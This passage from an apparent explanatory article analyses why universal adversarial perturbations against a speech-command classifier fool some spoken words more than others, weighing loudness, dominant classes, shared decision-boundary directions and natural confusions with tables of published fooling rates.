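Part of the gap in the five-trial averages may still be due to loudness. The perturbations for "left" are on average 7.9 dB quieter than those for "up", so making them louder would probably raise their average fooling rate of 40.6%, but would be unlikely to close the gap. The one perturbation for "left" with a relative loudness of −38.4 dB fools only 49.7% of clips, while those for "up" fool 74.7% at a slightly lower average loudness of −40.2 dB.

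The shape of a perturbation matters as well as its volume. In their attack on speech transcription, Neekhara and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random noise that had the same maximum amplitude. At one fairly low amplitude limit, the perturbation succeeded on 65% of recordings, far more than the noise did. Turning up the volume helps an attacker mainly when the perturbation already has a shape that affects the network's scores.

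### Quiet gaps around a word

A more careful version of the loudness explanation is based on individual frames instead of peaks. Most recordings of a single word have quieter stretches before and after it, whereas steady background noise fills the whole second. A perturbation can be far below the peak of a spoken clip and still dominate the quieter stretches. Vadillo and Santana measured the spoken word and the rest of the clip separately and confirmed that the perturbation is much more prominent outside the word.

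By a rough calculation, a perturbation at the full cap has an average power of 0.1² / 16,000, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the room noise around a word has the same power, the perturbation raises the energy of the frames around the word by 3 dB on average. A clip of steady machine noise might have a typical sample value of 0.0125, and therefore 250 times the power of the perturbation, so its energy would rise by less than 0.02 dB. The noise clip has a much lower peak than the word but no comparably quiet frames for the perturbation to change. This could explain part of the resistance of "silence", although it depends on how steady the noise in the test clips is, and the perturbation may be concentrated in frequency bands where the noise is weak.

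Loudness might also help explain the differences between the words, because longer words leave shorter gaps in a recording. The number of speech sounds in a word is a rough measure of its length. The five words with two sounds ("no", "go", "on", "up" and "off") have single-class fooling rates between 73.5% and 83.8%. The three words with three sounds ("yes", "down" and "right") range from 63.8% to 74.4%, and the two with four sounds have the lowest rates, 61.8% for "stop" and 49.7% for "left".

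The pattern is suggestive, but ten words are too few to rule out coincidence, and a longer word also gives the network more evidence to recognise it by. The "unknown" class doesn't fit well, since it includes many longer words, yet its perturbation fools 73.1% of clips. Gap length also can't easily explain why the fully universal perturbation of 2019 fools 43.4% of "stop" clips but no "left" clips.

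## Explanation two: the perturbation imitates one class

The fully universal perturbation of 2019 did not change the label of any "left" clip, although "left" recordings are about as loud as those of the other words. Vadillo and colleagues posted an explanation in 2020, and published it in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022, that fits this result much better than loudness does. In their account, a universal perturbation contains features that the network associates with one class. Adding it to clips of other classes moves many of them towards that class. A clip already in the class becomes an even clearer example of it, so its label stays the same.

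A feature here is any pattern in the sound that raises or lowers the network's scores, whether or not a listener would notice it. Suppose a perturbation raises the score for "left" by 3 relative to every other score. If the score for "go" was 2 higher than the score for "left" in a clip of "go", the network now labels the clip "left". If it was 4 higher, the label stays the same. In a clip of "left", the margin over every other class grows by 3, so the label cannot change. A real network responds somewhat differently to the same perturbation in each clip, so this protection may be incomplete.

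### Attractor and dominant classes

Vadillo and colleagues define two terms for a perturbation v and a classifier f with k classes:

- Class a is an attractor class for class i if adding v gives at least a share α of the clips in class i the label a, so that P(f(x + v) = a | f(x) = i) ≥ α.
- Class b is a dominant class if adding v gives at least a share β of the clips from all other classes the label b, so that P(f(x + v) = b | f(x) ≠ b) ≥ β. Alternatively, b is dominant if it is an attractor for at least a share ζ of the other classes.

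If a perturbation fooled every clip and spread the clips evenly over the eleven wrong classes, each would receive about 9% of them. The thresholds have to be higher than that, and Vadillo and colleagues set all three to at least one third. Under the alternative definition, a dominant class must therefore attract at least four of the other eleven classes.

When they discuss their results, they mostly use a looser figure, the share of fooled clips that end up in each class. This can make a class look more dominant than the formal definition would. For example, one of their perturbations fools only 30.1% of clips overall and sends 78% of those to "unknown". "Unknown" therefore receives about 25% of the clips from other classes, below the one-third threshold for β.

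### Where the fooled clips go

The ten later perturbations for Model A were allowed to produce any wrong label. The table shows which labels each one produces for the clips it fools, and how often it fools clips from the three classes that receive most of those clips.

| Perturbation | Fooled clips sent to "left" | Sent to "unknown" | Sent to "up" | Fooling rate for "left" | Fooling rate for "unknown" | Fooling rate for "up" |
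|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 3% | 2% | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 37% | 44% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 1% | 4% | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 42% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 78% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| 7 | 3% | 0% | 92% | 29% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 6% | 91% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 36% |
| 9 | 93% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 46% | 48% |
| 10 | 94% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 52% | 45% |

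"Left" or "unknown" is the most common wrong label for nine of the ten perturbations. The exception is perturbation 7, for which 92% of the fooled clips are labeled "up". It fools none of the "up" clips but 29% of the "left" clips, the highest rate for that class in the table.

A class also seems to get some protection when it receives only part of the fooled clips. Perturbation 2 divides its fooled clips almost equally between "unknown" and "left", and both classes have low fooling rates. Perturbation 4 sends 38% of its fooled clips to "unknown", and the fooling rate for that class is 26%, roughly half the rate when it receives almost none. With perturbation 6, only 1% of "left" clips change label even though the class receives just 17% of the fooled clips, which may be partly because "left" is a fairly resistant word anyway.

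A feedback effect probably produces the dominant class, although nothing in UAP-HC requires one. Once the perturbation has moved many clips closer to "left", the boundary with "left" is the nearest one for more of them, so DeepFool's later additions tend to point in the same direction.

### Barring the usual destinations

Vadillo and colleagues then tested whether they could prevent a class from becoming dominant. They removed "left" from the classes whose boundaries DeepFool could target, and made UAP-HC reject any addition that gave the current clip the label "left". They generated ten perturbations under this restriction, and ten more with both "left" and "unknown" barred.

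| Barred classes | Most common wrong label | Mean fooling rate, all classes | Mean rate for "left" | Mean rate for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "left" or "unknown" (9), "up" (1) | 37.9% | 5% | 32% |
| "left" | "unknown" (9), "up" (1) | 34.9% | 15% | 6% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" (7), "right" (2), "go" (1) | 33.8% | 25% | 42% |

Each time a class was barred as a destination, another class became the usual destination and became less vulnerable, rather than the clips spreading over many labels. Barring "left" tripled the average fooling rate for "left", and barring "unknown" as well raised that rate again. "Unknown" was nearly immune while it was the usual destination, but became one of the more vulnerable classes when it was barred.

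The clearest case is the one perturbation for which "go" became dominant. It sends 95% of the clips it fools to "go" but fools none of the "go" clips, while the other 29 perturbations in this experiment each fool at least 46% of "go" clips. When both usual destinations are barred, the fooling rate for the dominant class is 0% in all ten cases. A fixed trait of each word, such as its loudness or length, could not produce this pattern.

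The restrictions also lowered the mean fooling rate, from 37.9% to 34.9% and 33.8%. Both falls were statistically significant, but the difference between the two restricted averages was not. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that some classes may be naturally more dominant than others. The unrestricted results are consistent with this, because the five perturbations that send at least 87% of their fooled clips to "left" have a mean fooling rate of 41.8%, compared with 34.1% for the other five. But the restrictions also force UAP-HC to discard some useful additions, which could lower the rate whichever class is barred.

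### Why some classes become dominant

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who first saw dominant classes in image networks, suggested that these classes might occupy a larger part of the space of possible inputs. Vadillo and colleagues tested this by giving Model A a million random waveforms, with every sample drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The model labelled all of them "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is good evidence against the idea in its simplest form. However, these waveforms are loud white noise with about 700 times the norm of a perturbation at the cap, so the test gives little information about which class occupies most of the space near real speech.

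Their own explanation starts from the label that the model gives to the perturbation when there is no speech at all. They tracked three quantities while UAP-HC built each of the ten unrestricted perturbations:

- the fooling rate on the training clips;
- the share of training clips that the perturbation sends to the dominant class;
- the model's confidence that the perturbation on its own belongs to the dominant class.

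The fooling rate, the share sent to the dominant class, and the confidence tended to rise together. During the first pass through the training clips, the average correlation was 0.79 between the fooling rate and the confidence, 0.87 between the fooling rate and that share, and 0.91 between that share and the confidence. By the end, the model confidently classified the perturbation itself as the dominant class.

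These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. UAP-HC accepts only changes that raise the fooling rate, so anything else that grows during the search will correlate with it. Most fooled clips are classified as the dominant class, so the first two quantities are correlated almost by definition. A better test is to make a perturbation that resembles one class as closely as possible, without trying to fool any clips, and see whether it fools them.

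### Perturbations built only to resemble a class

Vadillo and colleagues ran this test by solving a different optimisation problem for each target class t:

maximise fₜ(v), subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 0.1

Here fₜ(v) is the model's confidence that the sound v, on its own, belongs to class t. Vadillo and colleagues ran the search 100 times for each of the twelve classes, each time starting from faint random noise and taking up to 100 gradient steps. The search used no speech recordings. They then added each finished sound to the test clips.

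| Target class | Mean fooling rate | Highest rate in 100 trials | Fooled clips sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 32.6% | 37.3% | 96% |
| unknown | 30.3% | 33.9% | 95% |
| up | 25.5% | 28.2% | 93% |
| stop | 25.1% | 27.2% | 92% |
| no | 23.5% | 25.8% | 93% |
| right | 23.3% | 27.3% | 92% |
| go | 23.0% | 25.7% | 92% |
| down | 22.6% | 24.7% | 87% |
| off | 21.6% | 24.5% | 92% |
| on | 19.5% | 22.4% | 88% |
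| silence | 17.9% | 21.7% | 84% |
| yes | 16.9% | 20.4% | 83% |

For every target class, the perturbations fooled a sizeable share of clips, and the model gave most of those clips the target's label. The average fooling rate for the target class was always about 0%. Imitating a class is therefore enough to make a universal perturbation and to protect that class from it.

The order of the targets also fits the earlier experiments well. "Left" and "unknown", which are usually the dominant classes, are the most effective targets by a statistically significant margin. "Up" comes next, and it became dominant most often when Vadillo and colleagues barred the other two. The match is less exact after that, since "stop" is almost as effective as "up" but never became dominant, while "right" and "go" did.

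Imitation does not fully explain UAP-HC's results. The average for target "left" is about four-fifths of the 41.8% that UAP-HC reached with the five perturbations that cause nearly everything to be classified as "left". Fitting the sound to real recordings evidently helps, perhaps because the features then remain recognisable when speech covers part of them.

Vadillo and colleagues conclude that a class becomes dominant when the model is especially sensitive to the patterns it associates with that class. This is plausible, but they infer the sensitivity only from the fooling rates it is supposed to explain, and they leave identifying the patterns to future work. So the experiments show that "left" is an unusually effective class to imitate on Model A, but not why.

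It is also unclear how such a quiet sound can add its own features to a much louder clip. The network may detect them mainly in the quiet stretches around a word, where the perturbation is most prominent. Adding the same perturbation to clips whose quiet stretches are filled with noise would test this.

### Dominant features in image perturbations

Research on images had already led to a similar idea. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave a network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately, and recorded its scores for all classes each time. They then correlated the scores for the sum with the scores for each part. When they added two ordinary photographs and the network gave the sum the same label as one of them, that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of cases.

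For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the network's scores for the image plus the perturbation correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation supplies the features and the image acts like noise. When a perturbation was made for a single image, the image still influenced the scores more than the perturbation did. They also found that targeted universal perturbations made from unrelated photographs worked almost as well as those made from the network's own training images. White images and random noise worked less well, so a realistic background helped, much as real speech seems to help UAP-HC.

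The comparison with Model A has limits. Zhang and colleagues found weaker dominance for untargeted universal perturbations, the kind that UAP-HC makes. The ten perturbations for Model A also do not change the label of more than half of all clips, so the speech in those clips does not act like mere noise.

More recent work also supports the idea of dominant features. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) converted the outputs of each layer into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and calculated their entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the deep layers of image networks, adding a targeted universal perturbation sharply lowered the entropy, almost to that of the perturbation alone. They then trained seven networks further on images altered to have low entropy, so that the networks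 would rely less on a few strong features. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell by only about two percentage points. This supports the account but doesn't prove it, because training on altered images can make a network more robust for several reasons.

Image attacks also show large differences between target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a universal attack on seven networks that succeeded 93.6% of the time on average when the target was "bicycle", but only 40.5% of the time when it was "road". It suggests that networks recognise some classes by broad features such as colour, which a small perturbation cannot easily reproduce. The success rate also depends on the network. For "road", it was 14.6% on a ResNet but 93.1% on a vision transformer. "Left" may likewise be easy to imitate on Model A because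 of how that network learned the word, not because of the word itself.

### Whether the imitated features are real

One theory of adversarial examples would explain why a network can classify a faint, noise-like sound as a word. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature φ useful if it correlates with the correct label. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, this means the average of y·φ(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust if small changes can remove or reverse the correlation. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize non-robust features, because they help it classify normal inputs.

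To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but now be labelled a cat. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random and 43.7% when they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify the new class in normal images.

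If this also holds for speech, a perturbation that Model A labels "left" would contain faint patterns common in real recordings of "left". Several replies give reasons for caution. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images that fooled one network but almost never fooled a newly trained one, and networks trained on these images learned nothing useful about the original task. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

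*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. It describes these features as shortcuts that depend on the training method. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of adversarial image and suggests that they form a continuum. Very small perturbations often exploited flaws specific to one trained network, while larger ones mostly changed features that other networks also used.

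In the most relevant comparison, *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations on a ten-class set of images. Networks trained on these perturbed, relabelled images reached 23.2% accuracy on normal images, compared with 74.5% when each image had its own perturbation. Yet the universal perturbations looked more like their target class to people than the individual ones did, with recognisable birds or cat faces in places. Making each universal perturbation from images of only one class raised the accuracy only to 23.9%. A universal perturbation can therefore clearly resemble its target class while containing only a small part of what a network needs to recognise that class.

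The perturbation may also not need to resemble the target at all. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attack can change one feature by altering many unrelated ones that overlap with it. The two theories may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

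The results of the experiments with barred classes and imitated classes hold for Model A whichever theory is right, but how far they should extend to other networks depends on the theory. If the features of "left" come from the recordings, other networks trained on the same data should often have the same dominant class. If the features are flaws of one trained network, or overlaps inside it, the dominant class could easily differ in another network.

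### Differences between the other classes

The imitation account explains which class escapes much better than it explains the order of the rest. The clearest example is "silence", which has a fooling rate that is never above 18% even though none of the thirty perturbations made with UAP-HC sends a noticeable share of clips to it. "No" and "stop" never become dominant either, but all thirty perturbations fool a larger share of "no" clips than of "stop" clips.

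The account also explains little about the single-class attacks. There, the perturbation has to push clips towards another class and cannot protect them by imitating their own, yet "left" is still much harder to fool than "no". Something other than dominance must make "left" harder to move, such as larger margins over the classes that a perturbation could imitate.

A word's vulnerability also depends on which class is dominant. The five perturbations that send nearly all their fooled clips to "left" fool 55% to 59% of "yes" clips. Those that send them mainly to "unknown" fool at most 37% of "yes" clips, except for perturbation 2, which divides its fooled clips evenly and fools 42%. To explain these differences, we would need to know how close each word is to each possible destination. That closeness may depend on boundary directions that many clips share or on which words the network already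 confuses.

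## Explanation three: directions shared by many decision boundaries

How easily a perturbation changes how a word is classified depends on where the decision boundaries lie around its recordings. DeepFool finds a small change that pushes an individual clip over a boundary. If many of these changes lie close to a few common directions, a single sound along those directions can push many clips over a boundary at once. Some classes may be less vulnerable because their clips are further from the boundary, or because the shared directions move their clips less toward it.

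### Margins and the effect of a fixed sound

Suppose that a clip x has a margin m over a rival class j, and let g be DeepFool's gradient difference for that class. If the boundary is flat, adding a perturbation v reduces the margin by g · v, so the clip changes to class j when:

g · v > m

Suppose that v has the same effect, s = g · v, on every clip in a class, and that only one rival class matters. The fooling rate is then the share of clips with a margin below s:

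fooling rate = P(m < s)

Suppose a perturbation reduces margins by 1. It fools 50% of a class whose margins are spread evenly from 0 to 2, but only 20% of a class whose margins are spread evenly from 0 to 5. If it reduced the first class's margins by only 0.4, it would fool 20% of that class too. A low fooling rate can therefore result from either large margins or a perturbation that has little effect on that class.

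The effect can also be negative, as it is for clips of a dominant class.

If margins were spread evenly from zero and the effects were equal, the single-class rates of 83.8% for "no" and 19.5% for "silence" would mean that the largest margin for "silence" was about 4.3 times the largest for "no". Vadillo and Santana did not publish margins for Model A, so it is unclear whether the real ratio is close to this.

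The direction of v matters a lot in such a large space. If a clip is at distance d from a boundary and θ is the angle between v and the shortest route there, the clip crosses when ‖v‖ cos θ > d. With 16,000 samples, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√16,000, or 0.008. Random noise at the cap of 0.1 therefore moves a clip only about 0.0008 towards a given boundary. To cross a boundary 0.02 away, a perturbation at the cap needs a cosine above 0.2, which a random direction will almost never have.

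### Shared directions in image networks

In their original study of universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated, for many images, the smallest change that altered the label given by CaffeNet, an image network. These changes were largely mixtures of a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the label of about 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same size. The perturbation from their own algorithm changed the label of 85%, so the choice of mixture also matters.

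A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), calculates how large a perturbation has to be if the decision boundaries are flat. The required size grows with √m when the shortest routes to the boundaries lie close to an m-dimensional space. For random noise, it grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the input. A linear classifier with twelve classes has an m of at most 11, so √m is at most about 3.3, while √d is about 126 for a one-second clip.

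However, this result assumes the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract v for each input. A single fixed v can fool only half the inputs of a linear classifier with two equally common classes, because it pushes the other half further from the boundary. In deep networks, m is also usually larger than the number of classes. The flat-boundary model therefore can't fully explain why such small universal perturbations work.

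### Curved boundaries

A boundary that bends towards an input is easier to reach. If c measures how quickly the effect of a perturbation grows along the direction of v, the condition for a change of label becomes approximately:

g · v + ½ c‖v‖² > m

When c is positive, the second term helps the attacker whether they add or subtract v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundaries of a small image network curved most strongly towards the inputs. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. They did about as well as the group's original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images, and better than random mixtures of the shortest routes to the boundary.

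*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) connected the curved directions to particular classes. In one example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made a network label it "frog", and the same pattern had a similar effect on most other images. Subtracting the pattern also pushed images towards "frog". Directions with almost no curvature had little effect on any class.

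Jetley and colleagues then reduced each image to its components along the most curved directions. The networks often kept most of their accuracy with relatively few directions per class, so these were the directions the networks normally used to classify images. Jetley and colleagues argue that this explains dominant classes, because a universal perturbation follows directions that the network already associates with particular classes.

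There are two reasons for caution about curvature. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, points out that the distance to a boundary determines how easily an input can be misclassified, and a curved boundary can still be far away. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that the boundaries of normally trained image networks curve away from nearby inputs on average, even within the directions where the boundary is closest.

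This doesn't rule out the theory, because the theory requires boundaries to bend towards the input only in a few directions shared by many images, and Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they measured. However, they chose their directions separately for each image. They also found that networks with more strongly curved boundaries were generally more vulnerable, in line with the earlier work.

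### Why curvature should matter for speech

Vadillo and colleagues left the curvature of Model A's boundaries to future work, but there is a good reason to think it matters. Turning a waveform upside down, so that every sample changes sign, does not alter the strength of any frequency. The clips x and −x therefore have the same MFCCs and get the same label. It follows that:

f(x − v) = f(−x + v)

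Subtracting a perturbation v from a clip is therefore equivalent to adding v to the clip with its polarity flipped. A universal perturbation isn't aligned with the waveform of any particular recording, so it should work about equally well on clips of either polarity. If so, −v should fool about as many clips as v, which would be easy to test.

If the decision boundaries were flat, the opposite would happen. A perturbation v that reduced the margin of x would widen the margin of −x by the same amount, so its average effect on the two would be zero. A universal perturbation must therefore rely largely on the boundaries' curvature when its effect is measured on the waveform. This is probably because a sound that isn't aligned with the speech adds energy on average, whether or not its polarity is inverted.

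### Finding shared directions in Model A

Vadillo and colleagues looked for shared directions in Model A with singular value decomposition, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used on CaffeNet. Given a collection of perturbations scaled to the same length, this method first finds the direction that captures as much of the collection as possible, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much of the collection it captures. If the perturbations have a lot in common, the first few singular values are large and the rest fall quickly.

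They applied the method to individual DeepFool perturbations in three forms:

- the waveform of the perturbation itself;
- the change that it makes to the clip's spectrogram;
- the change that it makes to the clip's MFCCs.

For comparison, they did the same with random noise, scaled to a norm of 0.1 before adding it to the clips. For waveforms, the singular values fell slowly for both the DeepFool perturbations and the noise, so there was no small set of shared directions. The values fell much faster in the other two forms. About 150 of a possible 3,960 directions captured most of the changes to the MFCCs.

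This is likely because very different waveforms can have similar spectra. At 16 kHz, one cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone lasts 16 samples. If two perturbations both contain this tone but it starts four samples later in one of them, their waveforms are at right angles, even though both add the same energy at the same frequency.

Rapidly falling singular values do not by themselves show that the boundaries share directions, because random noise produced changes even more concentrated in a few MFCC directions than DeepFool did. Much of the structure must therefore come from the MFCC calculation, and the important test is whether changes along these directions fool the model.

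### How well the shared directions work

For this test, Vadillo and colleagues changed the MFCCs directly. The table gives results for changes with a norm of 100, about the median norm of the changes that their ten universal perturbations make to the MFCCs of test clips.

| Test | Directions from DeepFool perturbations | Directions from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fooling rate, random mixtures of up to the first 100 directions | 48% | 17% |
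| Mean fooling rate, each of the first 50 directions alone | 56.3% | 18.7% |
| Share of the first 50 directions that send over half their fooled clips to "left" or "unknown" | 84% | 32% |

The large differences between the columns are good evidence that a small set of directions moves many different clips across a boundary. When Vadillo and colleagues mixed the first 500 DeepFool directions, the fooling rate dropped to about 18%. Dilution would explain most of this drop, because in an even mixture of 500 directions with a total norm of 100, the first 50 contribute a norm of only about 32.

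The shared directions also lead mainly to the usual dominant classes. For 31 of the first 50 DeepFool directions, "left" and "unknown" together receive more than 80% of the fooled clips, compared with about 18% if the clips were spread evenly across the wrong classes. Only one of the random-noise directions sends more than 70% of its fooled clips to these two classes.

Still, 16 of the 50 noise directions send over half their fooled clips to "left" or "unknown". These two classes therefore seem to attract clips even when the noise was not designed to fool the model, though less consistently.

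The experiment differs from a real attack because it adds the same change to the MFCCs of every clip, whereas a fixed sound changes each clip's MFCCs differently. An attacker may therefore not be able to create a sound that moves every recording's MFCCs along one of these directions. The results explain why universal perturbations can exist and which classes they tend to push clips into, but they don't include the fooling rate along each direction for each source class.

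### Do dominant classes fill more of the space?

"Left" and "unknown" become dominant even though they probably occupy a tiny share of the input space. Model A labelled all of a million random waveforms "silence", so the other eleven classes together probably occupy less than about three millionths of the space of possible clips. This is evidence against the explanation, suggested by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that dominant classes take up larger regions, so that a push in almost any direction might end in one of them.

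However, the million trials mostly repeat the same test, because these waveforms are so similar. A waveform of 16,000 random samples between −1 and 1 nearly always has a norm within 2% of 73, and all of the waveforms are white noise, with similar energy at every frequency.

Model A's training data may also explain why it labeled this sound "silence". *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) lists the dataset's six noise recordings as dishwashing, a cat meowing, a bicycle, a running tap, white noise and pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies. If Model A's training used all six, the model was explicitly trained to label white noise "silence".

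This may explain why the network is hard to fool on noise clips. Adding a faint, noise-like sound to white noise usually produces more noise, which the network still labels "silence". To change the label, the perturbation has to add a pattern that the network associates with speech, and steady noise may mask that pattern.

The margins may also be unusually large because the test clips closely resemble the training clips. *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024) leaves out the "silence" class because the same noise is likely to appear in both the training and test sets. Six one-minute recordings contain only about 360 non-overlapping one-second clips, fewer than the 408 "silence" clips in the test set. If the test clips come from these six recordings, many of them must overlap with each other, and probably with the training clips.

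The low fooling rate for "silence" could also be an average of very different rates for the individual recordings. If each recording supplied a sixth of the clips, a perturbation that fooled every clip from one recording and none from the others would have a fooling rate of about 17%, close to the observed rates. A meowing cat may well be easier to turn into a word than white noise. Separate fooling rates for each recording would show whether the recordings differ in this way.

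The million random waveforms are weak evidence about quiet clips because their typical sample value is 0.58, whereas Tang and Lin describe the "silence" class as soft background noise. Lowering the volume of white noise would change only the first MFCC in each frame, so quieter noise might get the same label. But the network can use that coefficient too, so the label might also change.

The search for sounds that imitate each class suggests that the boundaries are different at very low volumes. It started from noise with a norm of only about 0.07 and succeeded for all twelve classes, so other classes are very close to extremely faint noise. The recorded noise clips are probably between these two extremes of volume, where neither experiment measured the distance to the boundaries.

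### Why the directions favour "left" and "unknown"

The geometric account doesn't explain why Model A's shared directions lead to these two classes. This may be partly because of how Vadillo and colleagues collected the directions. If "left" is the nearest other class for many clips, many of the directions DeepFool found will point towards "left". Counting how often DeepFool reached each class would show whether this is the reason, or whether changes towards "left" are more alike than changes towards other words. Neither result would explain why training placed the boundaries where it did.

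"Unknown" is so varied that its region could plausibly border those of many commands, but this can't explain "left", which is a single word. Ordinary training may also be part of the reason that perturbed inputs end up mostly in a few classes. Paiton and colleagues found that training image networks on adversarial examples made the nearby wrong classes more evenly distributed for eight of the ten classes they studied.

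The account also doesn't fully explain why the classes that a perturbation moves differ in vulnerability. "No" could be more vulnerable than "stop" because its margins are smaller, because the perturbation affects it more strongly, or both, but the published experiments didn't measure either factor for each class. Model A's accuracy on unaltered clips is the best available clue to the margins, since a class that it often misclassifies probably also has many correctly classified clips with small margins.

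## Explanation four: words the classifier already confuses

Some classes may be easy to fool because the network can barely tell them from another class even without a perturbation. If many clips of "go" are just inside the boundary with "no", a faint sound is enough to push them across. This could happen because the word sounds like another command, as "go" sounds like "no". The clips may have mixed content, like those of "unknown", so that some are close to one command and some to another. Or the network may have learned the word badly. In all these cases, the network should also make more mistakes on the unaltered clips.

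### Accuracy on unaltered clips

The table shows the accuracy of two networks on the standard test set, starting with Model A's weakest class. Vadillo and Santana used Model B, a second network with the same architecture, to test whether their perturbations transfer.

| Class | Clips Model A misclassifies | Accuracy, Model A | Accuracy, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 137 of 408 | 66.4% | 71.1% |
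| no | 103 of 405 | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| go | 91 of 402 | 77.4% | 72.1% |
| down | 78 of 406 | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| off | 74 of 402 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| on | 51 of 396 | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| right | 45 of 396 | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| left | 42 of 412 | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| up | 34 of 425 | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| stop | 26 of 411 | 93.7% | 91.0% |
| yes | 25 of 419 | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| silence | 2 of 408 | 99.5% | 56.6% |

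"Unknown", "no" and "go" account for 331 of Model A's 708 errors, and all three are among the classes most vulnerable to universal perturbations. The same five spoken classes have the lowest accuracy in both networks. "Silence" is Model A's best class and Model B's worst, but across the other classes the correlation between the two networks' accuracies, calculated from the table, is about 0.90. The five classes are therefore probably difficult because of the words, the recordings or the networks' shared design, and not because of chance in training one network.

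A class with low accuracy does not necessarily have a high fooling rate, because the fooling rate counts only clips that the network classifies correctly. If a quarter of the "no" recordings cut off the word and the network gets all of these wrong, the other three quarters could still be clear recordings on which the network is hard to fool.

A class's accuracy is the share of its clips with a margin above zero, and its fooling rate depends on how many of those positive margins are small, so the link between the two depends on how the margins are distributed. If two classes have accuracies of 75% and 95% and their margins follow bell curves of the same width, a perturbation that lowers every margin by one standard deviation fools about 50% of the correctly classified clips in the first class and 22% in the second. If the margins are instead spread evenly, from −1 to 3 in the first class and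 from −0.2 to 3.8 in the second, lowering them all by 1 fools 33% and 26%. The same 20-point gap in accuracy therefore comes with a 28-point gap in fooling rate in the first case and a 7-point gap in the second.

### The same perturbations applied to every class

Vadillo and colleagues made perturbations that each imitate one class, without using any speech. These allow a fairly even comparison, because every source class is tested with the same perturbations except those that imitate the class itself. They published the average fooling rate for every combination of source and target. The second column below is calculated from those rates by averaging each source class over the eleven other targets.

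| Source class | Average fooling rate | Most effective target | Fooling rate, perturbation made for this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 42% | no (72%) | 80.1% |
| no | 40% | go (69%) | 83.8% |
| unknown | 37% | right (51%) | 73.1% |
| up | 37% | stop (58%) | 75.5% |
| on | 30% | unknown (54%) | 75.7% |
| off | 28% | up (56%) | 73.5% |
| left | 24% | right (40%) | 49.7% |
| down | 24% | no (46%) | 65.5% |
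| right | 16% | left (40%) | 63.8% |
| yes | 15% | left (43%) | 74.4% |
| stop | 12% | up (26%) | 61.8% |
| silence | 12% | up, go (15% each) | 19.5% |

The percentages in the third column count every source clip that changes label, whatever the new label is.

The correlation between the average fooling rate and Model A's accuracy is −0.74, or −0.69 without "silence". With twelve classes, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than about ±0.58 only one time in twenty, so this is fairly good evidence that classes with more natural errors are easier to fool. "Up" is the main exception, and leaving it out strengthens the correlation to −0.87.

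The link with accuracy is weaker for perturbations made with UAP-HC. For the single-class attacks the correlation is −0.60, but it weakens to −0.43 without "silence", a value that could easily arise by chance. The correlation is −0.46 for the fully universal perturbation of 2019 and −0.45 for the averages of the ten later ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how a class will fare against these attacks.

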